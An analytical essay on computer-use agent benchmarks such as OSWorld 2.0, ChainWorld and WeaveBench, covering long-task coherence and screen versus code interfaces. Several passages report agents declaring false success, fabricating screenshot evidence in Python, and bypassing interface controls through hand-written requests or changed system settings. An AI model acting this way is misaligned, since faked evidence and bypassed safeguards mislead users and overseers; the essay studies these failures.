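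Agents can also complete a task without repairing the damage from a mistake. In *SecondChance*, 84 continuations on one set of everyday apps passed the original task's checker, but 40 of them left the error uncorrected, in some cases a duplicate payment. A success rate based on such a checker would count those 40 as successes.

The newest models may be getting better at noticing their mistakes. GPT-6.1-sol told the simulated customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs without a repair plan, while none of the other 11 models did so in more than 6%. With no help, it corrected 24% of those errors.

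## Whether agents stay coherent over long tasks

An agent can correct a wrong figure only if it still has the right one or knows where to find it. Over several hundred steps, it must keep track of many such figures, the user's instructions, and the work it has already done. The original OSWorld barely tests this, because its tasks take about 30 steps. On June 26, 2026, XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0*, whose tasks are about ten times as long.

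### An hour and a half of work at a time

The benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median one would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task. The designers wanted the length to come from steps that depend on one another, so they avoided tasks that only repeat one operation or string unrelated jobs together. The facts an agent needs are in emails, bank records, chat messages and old forms, and the agent has to carry them from one program to another.

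The designers built copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a visa portal, to keep the tasks the same from run to run. In ten tasks the situation changes while the agent is working, for example because a manager sends a new instruction. In six the agent may need to ask the user a question, and a language model playing the user answers from a fixed set of facts.

The human times are rough estimates. Two annotators gave a range for each task, such as two to five hours, and the designers combined the midpoints. About 90% of the tasks came from a small team that had studied the software through tutorials and documentation, so most tasks imitate professional work rather than come directly from professionals.

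Scripts check the finished work against an average of 27 requirements per task, and a language model judges the roughly 12% of points that scripts can't check. Strict completion, which Epoch AI uses for its chart, counts only tasks in which every check passes. An agent that fills in a form correctly except for one date might earn 96% of the points under partial scoring and nothing under strict scoring.

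### A reimbursement claim in 492 steps

The expense claim with the Airbnb receipt covers a conference in San Diego and a talk at Stanford. The agent starts with the reimbursement policy open in a word processor and the email, bank and expense websites open in browser tabs. The user mentions that an earlier expense report contains the necessary personal details. *OSWorld 2.0* follows Claude Opus 4.7 through the job:

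| Step | Program | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Word processor | Read which account code goes with each type of expense, and what to attach |
| 10 | Email | Found the registration, flight and accommodation receipts |
| 97–102 | Email | Opened receipts for stays costing $1,230.62 and $2,353.99 |
| 139 | Expense website | Opened an old report to find the employee number and cost centre |
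| 249 | Bank | Matched two flights and two stays to the receipts |
| 274 | Terminal | Ran a script that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents |
| 290 | Expense website | Started filling in the new claim |
| 492 | Expense website | Submitted it with five expense lines and three attachments |

The agent read the policy 281 steps before it began the form, and the first receipts nearly 200 steps before. It still got most of the claim right, apart from the daily allowance and the missing images.

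*OSWorld 2.0* attributes such losses to forgetting, because agents keep what they have learned only in their own condensed reasoning, and details drop out as the task goes on. That is plausible, but the record also fits other explanations. The agent may have misunderstood the allowance rule when it first read it, or carelessly left out the images at step 274. A researcher could test for forgetting by giving the agent the policy again at step 290 and checking whether it got the allowance right. The agent could also have reopened the policy itself before submitting, although by then it had only eight of its 500 allowed steps left.

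Another task depends on facts that change. An accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase order form according to a manager's rules. While the agent reads the requests, the manager makes an exception for an expensive camera, then raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. The agent has to notice each message and revisit rows it has already decided. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form in order but missed a late approval, and GPT-5.5 overwrote a row it should have left alone.

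Agents can also keep track of a requirement over a long task. In one task, a student applying for a visa needed to show $18,000 in funds but had supplied a bank certificate for $12,000. The agent completed all nine questionnaires, then stopped before signing at step 283 and told the user about the shortfall. When the user supplied a new certificate, the agent noticed that the file came from a hidden folder and had the same account number and dates as the old one, so it asked the user again.

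### What a score of 20.6% implies

The best agent at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, which fully completed 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. By the earlier formula for compounding errors, which assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, finishing half of a set of 318-step tasks requires a per-step reliability *p* such that

p³¹⁸ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.998

That allows one fatal error in about 459 steps. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 13.9% of the tasks without sending several actions per turn, would make one fatal error in about 161 steps. To reach 50% completion, it would have to avoid or repair about two thirds of those errors.

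But the errors are clearly not independent. Suppose Opus 4.8 had a separate 54.8% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checks. It would then pass them all with probability

0.548²⁷ ≈ 0.00000009

or about once in 11 million tasks, whereas it actually did so about once in five. Its successes cluster, so that it gets everything right on some tasks and much less on others. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned about 43% of the points.

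One would expect failed checks to cluster if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, or if one mistake causes many checks to fail. For example, an agent that never finds the employee number fails every check that depends on it. Either could produce clustering without the agent becoming steadily more confused as a task goes on.

### How success falls with length

*OSWorld 2.0* breaks strict completion down by how long each task would take a person:

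| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*OSWorld 2.0* calls the length of a task "a hard limit" for current agents. The zeros in the last row aren't conclusive, because that row covers only 17 tasks. If GPT-5.5's true success rate there were 5%, it would still have about a 42% chance of failing all 17. The comparison doesn't include Opus 4.8, the strongest model at launch.

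The upper rows are more surprising. If an agent risked a fatal error at a constant rate per minute of human work, and completed 24% of half-hour tasks, it should complete almost no two-hour tasks:

0.24⁴ ≈ 0.003

GPT-5.5 completed 16.7% of the tasks of about that length. On tasks of up to roughly two and a quarter hours, its success rate fell far more slowly with length than accumulating errors would predict. Most of its failures on these tasks therefore probably came from obstacles in particular tasks, which short tasks can contain as easily as long ones. Its success rate dropped sharply on tasks longer than that. It completed 14 of the 70 shorter tasks but only one of the 38 longer ones, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The longest tasks may exceed what the agent can keep track of, or they may contain more of those obstacles.

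Raising the step limit helps only up to a point. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0* that compares limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks at each limit. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 4.6% to 13.0% when its limit went from 150 to 300. At 500 steps, its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, but it fully completed only about one more task.

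### What agents leave undone

*OSWorld 2.0* divided the attempts into stretches of five steps and labelled what the agent was doing in each. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing earlier work. An agent that made no mistakes would have nothing to repair, but these agents left most tasks unfinished and often believed they were done, so the low figure looks like a weakness. GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared success in 90 of its 108 attempts. A shortage of steps or time seriously limited it in just one, so it nearly always had room for checks that it didn't make.

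The paper also concludes that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining "hidden state", meaning facts that the instructions don't give and that the agent must find, track across many items and keep up to date. This conclusion comes from an audit of where individual attempts got stuck, but the scores give it little support. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.5% of the points on tasks with many items to track and 50.4% on tasks with unstated facts, both slightly above its average of 49.1%. It did worse on tasks that involved following a tutorial, editing media or judging layout. The tasks differ in many other ways, so these averages can't show whether the conclusion is right.

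Errors in the benchmark may also cause some of the failures. About 40% of attempts by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are labeled as having a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or the scoring recorded. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 lost points only because of how the checker compared values. Strict completion is very sensitive to scoring errors. If each of 27 checks wrongly rejected good work 1% of the time, a perfect agent would get credit for completing only about 76% of the tasks.

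### The scores since June

According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official results stopped on June 25, so later scores come mostly from the companies that make the models. Steel.dev records who ran each test and under what conditions:

| System | Fully completed | Partial score | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's designers |
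| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% | 66.9% | Run by Meta, August release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Run by OpenAI, August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic, August release, modified tasks and grading |

XLANG Lab's August release changed some of the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic made further changes for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade the parts that need a language model, whereas the designers used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such differences can have a large effect on scores. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with strict completion of 31.4% and 44.3%, and no explanation for the gap. No whole number of tasks out of 108 comes to 44.3%, so that row probably leaves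 some tasks out. The leaderboard also lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%, seven points above Meta's own figure.

Partial scores seem to vary less between sources. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports 70.6%, OpenAI lists 70.2% on the offline tasks, and Snorkel AI lists 68.3% in the lower of its two rows. Differences of a few points between models in the table mean little, but the overall rise is much too large to come from grading alone. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5, and neither score came from OpenAI.

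The newest figures come from a revised test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published with the model in November 2026, gives partial scores on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1:

| Model | Partial score, OSWorld 2.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Fable 5.1 and Astra both score about six points higher on the new version than on the earlier one, so the new version is probably somewhat easier or more leniently graded. That would account for about half of the 11-point difference between Fable 5.2's score and Fable 5.1's original score. Anthropic doesn't report a strict completion rate, and it can't be calculated from the partial score.

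As on the original OSWorld, the models made these gains with the same screen, mouse and keyboard, so access can't have been the main obstacle. Better harnesses may explain part of the rise. Many of the newer runs let the model send several actions per turn, and Google's harness also condenses the history as it grows. Defenders of the modest access view can still argue that a little more training brought out coherence the models already had. The speed of the rise is consistent with that argument, but the developers haven't said how much training the gains took.

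The rise also challenges sceptics who expected coherence to require a new kind of model. Within about ten weeks of the benchmark's release, Fable 5.1 had doubled the best score at launch. Still, agents in *OSWorld 2.0* start each task afresh and have at most 500 steps, so the benchmark doesn't test Patel's main concern, which is whether agents can learn on the job.

### Joining short tasks together

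A long task usually differs from a short one in more than length, since it may also involve harder software or more unusual files. Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *ChainWorld*, avoided this problem by building long tasks out of short ones. They joined tasks from the original OSWorld into 347 chains of two, three or four, choosing combinations in which no task would destroy what the next one needed. They ran each chain in two ways, giving the agent either all the instructions at the start or each new instruction only after it had finished with the previous one. Both versions had the same total budget of 75 steps per task.

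| Model | Chains completed, all at once | Chains completed, one at a time | Tasks completed, all at once | Tasks completed, one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 had the best result, completing 31% of chains, which is slightly more than expected if each task succeeded or failed independently. An agent that completed each task independently 63% of the time would finish about 40% of chains of two, 25% of chains of three and 16% of chains of four, or about 27% overall. The 31% result is therefore not evidence that agents become less reliable over several tasks, since failing one task didn't make failure on the others in its chain more likely.

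The effect of chaining appears instead in the success rate on individual tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 63% of the tasks when it received one instruction at a time and 49% of the same tasks when it received them together. Having several goals at once evidently made it worse at each. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because Siu and colleagues checked each task immediately in the one-at-a-time version but only at the end in the other, when later work could have spoiled an earlier result. They also didn't run each task on its own under the same conditions, so the full effect of chaining is unknown.

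A language model classified 320 of the failures. When the agent had all the instructions at once, 72% of failures were near misses, such as a file with a wrong value or format. When instructions came one at a time, near misses fell to 47% of failures, and in another 15% the agent declared a later task finished after one action or none. A developer could probably remove that last habit with light training or a better prompt. Near misses come more from failing to check details than from losing track of the task.

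Siu and colleagues warn against treating chain length as a measure of difficulty. When given all the instructions at once, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of chains with two tasks, 4% with three and 13% with four. Each chain was run only once, so reversals like the rise from three tasks to four may be due to chance or to which tasks happened to fall into each group.

### The same task ten times

A long task requires an agent to do many ordinary things correctly in a row, so it matters how reliably it does each one. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so it completed about 42% of them in some runs but not others.

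These figures help explain why picking the best of ten attempts raised Agent S3's score only to 69.9%. If the runs are comparable, the judge failed to pick a successful attempt on about 8% of the tasks, and no attempt succeeded on another 22%. The 42% of tasks that the agent completed in some attempts but not others are the most interesting for the access view, because the agent has shown that it can do them.

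Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the inconsistency, running each task three times. They first removed the randomness in how models choose their words, which made two small models more consistent and a third one less consistent. Cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the checker required, without explaining how to do it:

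| Model | All three runs succeed, original wording | All three runs succeed, clarified wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Much of the apparent inconsistency came from agents guessing differently each time at what an ambiguous request meant. Being more coherent would not help an agent determine which interpretation the checker would accept, though a careful assistant might ask. When a simulated user told Kimi what was wrong after each failure and let it retry up to five times, its score rose to 63.4%. With retries but no explanation, it reached 49.6%.

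Lastly, the researchers gave the agents plans drawn from earlier attempts at the same task. Two rounds raised GPT-5's score from 57.6% to 65.1% but slightly lowered Claude's. GPT-5 often had a dependable method available but didn't reliably choose it, which is a form of unused ability. However, the researchers had to know which earlier attempts had succeeded before they could write the plans.

### Keeping the record outside the model

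If agents fail on long tasks because they lose track, software that keeps track for them should help. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three copies of a model. A manager keeps a written list of what the task requires, what is finished and what the agents have learned, and assigns one piece of work at a time. An executor carries out each piece with a fresh context window, so it doesn't have to process hundreds of old steps. An auditor, which can inspect the computer but not change it, then checks the result, and the manager marks the piece as finished only if the auditor confirms it. The cycle can repeat up to 25 times.

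In one example, Qwen 3.7-Plus, working in an ordinary harness, recognised that a dialog in the network analysis program Wireshark had stopped responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the record listed the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later executors looked for that evidence in other ways. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

On *OSWorld 2.0*, Qwen's strict completion rose from 2.8% to 8.3% and its partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from seven completed tasks to twelve on a subset of 34. But the earlier runs used only the screen, one action at a time, while the later runs could also use the command line. Some of the gain probably came from the extra tools. Qwen also wrote 3.6 times as much text per task in the later runs.

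Ma and colleagues made a fairer comparison on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine the screen and the command line. Qwen's success rate in Claude Code rose from 51.8% to 80.7% when they added their system. The same model played all three roles, so it could evidently plan, keep records and check results well enough when the harness made it do each separately. This is some of the best evidence that harnesses can release coherence. However, the system more than doubled the total tokens used, and the researchers didn't test the fresh contexts, the written record and the auditor separately, so it isn't clear that memory caused the improvement.

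Ma and colleagues found smaller gains, and some losses, where a task depended mainly on one skill such as mathematics or visual judgement. An auditor can send bad work back, but it can't give the executor a skill the executor lacks. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Qwen with this harness still finished fewer than half as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.8 did without it.

### How far computer use trails software

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

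P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(h / t)))

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success declines. With β at 0.6, METR's average for software tasks, each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores in several fields up to March 2025. Horizons for software, mathematics and scientific questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a minute or two, but were growing about as fast, roughly two years behind. METR suggested that poor tooling might be the cause, since most failures on the original OSWorld involved inaccurate clicks, but noted that this wouldn't explain similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of the page.

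The estimate for OSWorld is very uncertain. METR had only overall scores, so it used the β from software tasks, and it based task lengths on how long students took, though the students failed more than a quarter of the tasks. METR's later page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still relies mainly on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields.

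*OSWorld 2.0* offers a rough check on the formula. Starting from GPT-5.5's 24% on tasks of about half an hour, the formula predicts about 9% at two hours and 5% at four. The actual results were 17% and zero, which are compatible with the predictions given how few tasks there were. The formula was also much closer than the constant-risk calculation.

By the same formula, Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of tasks with a typical length of 96 minutes, has a horizon of about 20 minutes, and Claude Fable 5.1, which completed 41.7%, has a horizon of about 65 minutes. If these figures and METR's are both roughly right, the horizon for computer use doubled every three to four months between March 2025 and September 2026. That rate is within the range METR found for software and reasoning, but the earlier and later figures come from different benchmarks, and Anthropic modified the later one.

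## Whether agents do better with code and tools than with the screen

Computer use may lag behind programming because models have had less practice at it, or because a screen is a poor way for a language model to use a computer.

A spreadsheet program stores a table as rows of values, draws it as pixels for people to read, and turns mouse movements into changes to the rows. An agent working on screen has to read the values from an image and change them with the mouse at every step, while a short script could read and change the rows directly. The strongest form of the argument for code and tools is that developers connected models to computers through the screen, which makes least use of what models do well, and then mistook the poor results for a lack of ability.

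*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that better planning isn't enough if an agent still has to click through every menu, because a single misplaced click can derail the task. Its example is finding every image in a set of nested folders, resizing them all and compressing the result, which takes either a long series of clicks or one script. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that screenshots and a mouse impose a "human-interaction prior" on the model. It proposes keeping the screen but also giving the model code and the accessibility tree, and letting it choose among them.

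Aschenbrenner also thought that models already had the ability, but his remedy was different because he wanted them to use the same applications as everyone else. If they do have the ability, the same model should avoid many of its failures when it is given the same task through code or tools.

### The same model without the screen

The cleanest test of this is in an appendix to *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-5.5 on the OSWorld tasks in two ways. One agent worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The other never saw the screen and used only typed commands and code, including a programming interface that controls the browser. The model, the tasks and the wording of the instructions were the same.

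The agent without the screen completed 79.1% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for the agent with the screen. This difference of six or seven tasks could easily be due to chance. The agent without the screen also needed about half as many turns per task, 14.3 compared with 29.0.

Li and colleagues had a GPT-5.5 judge inspect the machine and decide whether the user got what they asked for, and people reviewed the judge's reasoning. This replaced OSWorld's own checkers, which sometimes look for a particular state of the interface. The judge could miss a correct refusal of an impossible task if the refusal appeared only on screen, so the small lead for code may not be real.

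Using the screen made these tasks slower for GPT-5.5 but not noticeably harder. The result suggests that OSWorld tasks depend on the screen even less than Epoch AI had estimated.

About a fifth of the tasks still failed without the screen. If the screen had caused most of the original failures, removing it should have eliminated most of them. But the totals don't show whether the two agents failed the same tasks. If they failed different ones, each interface was causing failures that the other didn't, and an agent with both interfaces should do much better than either agent.

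### When the commands are missing

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, got a very different result on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. For each task, every agent had the same goal, starting state and checker. Screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type. Command-line agents could change things only through CLI-Anything, an open-source project that packages an application's functions as commands. The prompts barred both groups from writing their own programs or editing files directly, because the researchers wanted to compare interfaces, not coding ability.

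| Model | Screen | Ready-made commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The same models completed about two or more times as many tasks on screen as from the command line. However, the harness changed along with the interface, since the command-line agents ran inside Codex or Claude Code.

Often the command an agent needed didn't exist or didn't work. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. In one task, agents had to add four chapter labels to an Audacity recording. Screen agents added them through the program's menus, but no command reliably saved labels to the project. Commands worked better for drawing a four-page diagram in draw.io. They created pages, shapes and connectors directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram undrawn.

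Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, using the checkers to find what was missing. With the repaired set, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The higher figure is an upper limit on how much better commands could help, since GPT-5.5 had built them to pass these checks. It also doesn't prove that commands work better than the screen, because nobody ran GPT-5.5 on the screen version.

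GPT-5.5 still failed about 135 of the 440 tasks, even though the repaired commands could satisfy every check in tests of each application. Some commands may have behaved differently in the middle of a real task. But when an agent has a working command for everything and doesn't have to aim a mouse, the interface can't explain many of its failures.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the on-screen agents written directions for 176 tasks, covering the menu paths, dialogs and order of actions. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task, and it worked about a fifth faster. Not knowing where to find things had slowed the agent down but had rarely made it fail.

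The choice of tasks can favour either interface in such comparisons. *OpenComputer* (2026), from which Zhou and colleagues took their starting tasks, compares the two on 343 tasks that suit both. Screen agents passed more of these tasks than Claude Code did from the command line, with GPT-5.4 passing 75.2%. Claude Code was faster, however, taking 141 seconds per task compared with 288 for GPT-5.4. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) uses 45 phone tasks chosen to favour the command line. On these, all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents, which completed at most 11% of the tasks that spanned several apps. The command-line and screen agents used different models, so the size of that gap can't be attributed to the interface alone.

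### Adding tools to the screen

Most developers now add tools to the screen instead of replacing it. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, measured how much this helps. They gave agents 158 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call other software. One call could install an extension in the code editor VS Code, which takes at least four actions on screen. They ran each system three times with the tools and three times without them, keeping the model and tasks the same. These are the averages with a limit of 50 steps:

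| System | Screen only | Screen and tools | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| Agent S2.5 (o3 plus a model that finds the controls) | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 |

o3 is the main model in two of these rows. By itself it nearly doubled its score with the tools, but when a second model was already finding the controls, the tools added only 2.4 points. Agent S2.5 has other machinery too, but the likeliest reading is that the tools mostly made up for o3's poor aim. Once something else handled the aiming, they had much less ability left to release.

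The way Jia and colleagues made some of the tools may have inflated the gains. They asked o3 to solve every OSWorld task in code, turned the 72 solutions that worked into tools, and added these to a larger set from existing collections. Reviewers removed tools that fitted only one task, but some of the remaining tools still came from the test itself. The exercise also offers some support for the wrong-interface view, because o3 solved 72 tasks in code, a fifth of the benchmark, but only about 46 on screen. However, the conditions weren't matched, and o3 may have had more chances in code.

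Jia and colleagues also conclude that models use tools too little, since even Claude Sonnet 4 had a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3%. The name is misleading. The measure is the share of all tasks that an agent completed while making the recommended choice, meaning a tool where one would help and no tool elsewhere. It can't exceed the success rate, which for Claude was 43.3%. Claude therefore made the recommended choice in about 84% of the tasks it completed:

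36.3 / 43.3 ≈ 0.84

Tasks that required combining tools were harder. On tasks that needed four rounds of tool calls, Claude completed none on screen and 16.7% with the tools. Offering more tools can also lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when it was given all 158 tools instead of only those relevant to the open application.

The small gains for the stronger systems help answer the question that the GPT-5.5 experiment left open. *MCPWorld* (2025) describes another benchmark that allows both routes, and Li and colleagues quote its figures as 70.7% on screen, 53.2% with tools and 75.1% with both. If agents failed on very different tasks on screen and with tools, having both should have helped far more. Many of the difficulties that make an agent fail on screen seem to make it fail in code as well.

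*CoAct-1* reported a larger advantage, but its design doesn't show whether code caused it. In this system, o3 assigns each part of a task either to a programmer, the smaller model o4-mini, or to a screen operator, a model that OpenAI trained for computer use. In August 2025 the system completed 60.76% of OSWorld, compared with 55.98% for Agent S2.5, and averaged about 10 steps per task, compared with 15 for leading screen agents. Song and colleagues changed the models and the division of labour as well as adding code, so any of these changes could explain the five-point difference in scores.

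*Hybrid Computer Use* is a more recent attempt to give an agent every way of operating a computer. It mainly improves how the agent uses the accessibility tree. In one call, the model can act on several controls, wait for an expected change such as a dialog opening, and receive a short list of what changed. Just before each action, the software checks that the control still exists, or that the windows haven't moved since the last screenshot, and cancels the action if the check fails.

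On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 72.37% with this interface, 3.55 points more than with an open-source alternative called CUA Driver. CUA Driver also offers code, the accessibility tree and the screen, so this comparison measures how well the interface is designed, not whether code works better than clicking. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.19% of the tasks, about four percentage points more than in its official run, at 20% lower cost. These gains are worthwhile, but Claude Opus 5 still didn't fully complete nearly two thirds of the tasks, even with all three channels and a carefully built interface.

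### What still goes wrong when the agent has everything

The main experiment in *WeaveBench* uses tasks that need both the screen and the command line, such as reading a fault off a live dashboard and then correcting a configuration file. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 35.1% of these with both, 1.8% with the screen alone and 3.5% with the command line alone. A large gap was to be expected, because the benchmark included only tasks that neither could handle by itself.

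Li and colleagues classified 1,735 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, all of which could use both the screen and code or tools. They attributed fewer than 4% of the failures to misreading the screen and 30.4% to poor discipline over long tasks. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to play a word game and submit word lists, a log, a report and three screenshots. It stopped at step 38 with about 160 steps left and four of the six items missing, and it acknowledged the missing work in its own report.

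Another 35.2% involved faked evidence, which code makes easier to produce. For example, when an astronomy viewer wouldn't start, Claude Opus 4.7 drew three images in Python and saved them under the file names of the screenshots it needed, although the instructions let agents report that they had skipped an item. A judge that looked only at the finished files passed 53.5% of GPT-5.5's attempts, while one that also examined how the model had produced the files passed 33.3%.

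None of this comes from a lack of access. Ma and colleagues tried a record-keeping harness on the same benchmark, and it helped Qwen a great deal without giving it any new access.

Using both the command line and the screen can also create mistakes. GPT-5.4 corrected a Word document by editing its underlying file from the command line, then opened it in LibreOffice, which still showed the old version. The agent concluded that its correction had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the corrected file with an outdated one.

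### Two ways through the same tasks

On *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent can do much of the work either on screen or through a terminal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 performed almost equally well but divided their effort differently. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the graphical interface.

GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in each attempt, and people checked the labels. One attempt can have several:

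| Problem in the attempt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread or mishandled the screen | 20.4% | 46.3% |
| Kept retrying without progress | 56.5% | 90.7% |
| Drifted from the plan or goal | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| Final result not exactly as required | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Stopped too early or wrongly declared success | 83.3% | 79.6% |

GPT-5.5 had less than half as much trouble with the screen and got stuck in fewer loops, as the wrong-interface view predicts for an agent that works mostly in code. But it was just as likely to leave the result inexact and slightly more likely to stop too soon. These are different models with one run each, so the comparison can't show that working in code caused the differences, and the paper uses the styles only as descriptions. The results do fit the experiments that held the model fixed, in which agents using code saved time and avoided clicking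 problems but left many tasks unfinished.

The purchase-order task, in which a manager keeps revising the rules, illustrates the difference. GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row while directly editing one of the text files that make up a modern workbook. Claude worked in the visible spreadsheet and missed the late approval. MiniMax M3 made both mistakes.

The interface may have contributed to GPT-5.5's error, since someone looking at the sheet would have seen that the row was already in use. It had little to do with Claude's error, because the approval was an ordinary message that an agent could have read through any interface, as long as it thought to check. A tool that pushed new messages to the agent would help, but the agent would still have to connect the message to a decision it had already made.

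If a failure disappears once the same model can use code, as many of o3's did, the interface caused it. Lost requirements and skipped checks mostly persist when the model works without the screen, so they come from the model, or from a harness that doesn't make it keep track. The audit by Dong and colleagues is consistent with this.

Working in code can also produce something that only resembles what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on an animated slide transition and understood the technique, but generated a series of still images instead of the editable objects the task required.

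Working through code can also bypass controls that exist for a reason. In the hotel task with the drifting advertisement, GPT-5.5 stopped using the buttons and searched the website's code for the requests behind them. It sent one of those requests directly, using the logged-in session, and reached the checkout through a URL it had written itself. It received full marks. The user had asked for that room, so no harm followed, but the same method would work on a button that was disabled to prevent a mistake. *OSWorld 2.0* records the visible interface being bypassed in 27 of GPT-5.5's 108 attempts and 45 of Claude's. Claude's usual method was to change system settings.

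### Practice with code, and software without it

Language models have been trained far more on code than on screens, which complicates all of these comparisons. If a model does better with code, the reason may be that the screen is a bad interface for it, or only that the model has had less training on screens.

The agents' habits suggest that practice matters a great deal. In *WeaveBench*, GPT-5.5 had a ready-made tool for taking screenshots, but it took them by shell command more than twice as often, and it moved the mouse or pressed keys through code hundreds of times. Models also did much better in their own maker's software, although the screen controls were the same everywhere:

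| Model | In Claude Code | In OpenAI's Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% |

An unfamiliar set of tools therefore puts a model at a disadvantage, which may partly explain why the CLI-Anything agents did so badly. Wang and colleagues found that a page of instructions for their interface cut the share of calls rejected for bad formatting from 17.37% to 1.36%. Since a page of text nearly eliminated the problem, this is a very clear case of unused ability, though it concerns the use of tools and not the work itself.

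The advantage of code has also shrunk as models have trained more on screens. Tools nearly doubled the score of o3, which had no specialised training in computer use, but added about three points for Claude Sonnet 4, which did. In 2026, GPT-5.5 did about equally well with and without the screen. The experiments differ in design, so this isn't a measured trend. Still, lack of training explains the pattern better than the screen being a poor interface for any language model, because more training should not then have closed so much of the gap. Working through the screen does remain slower.

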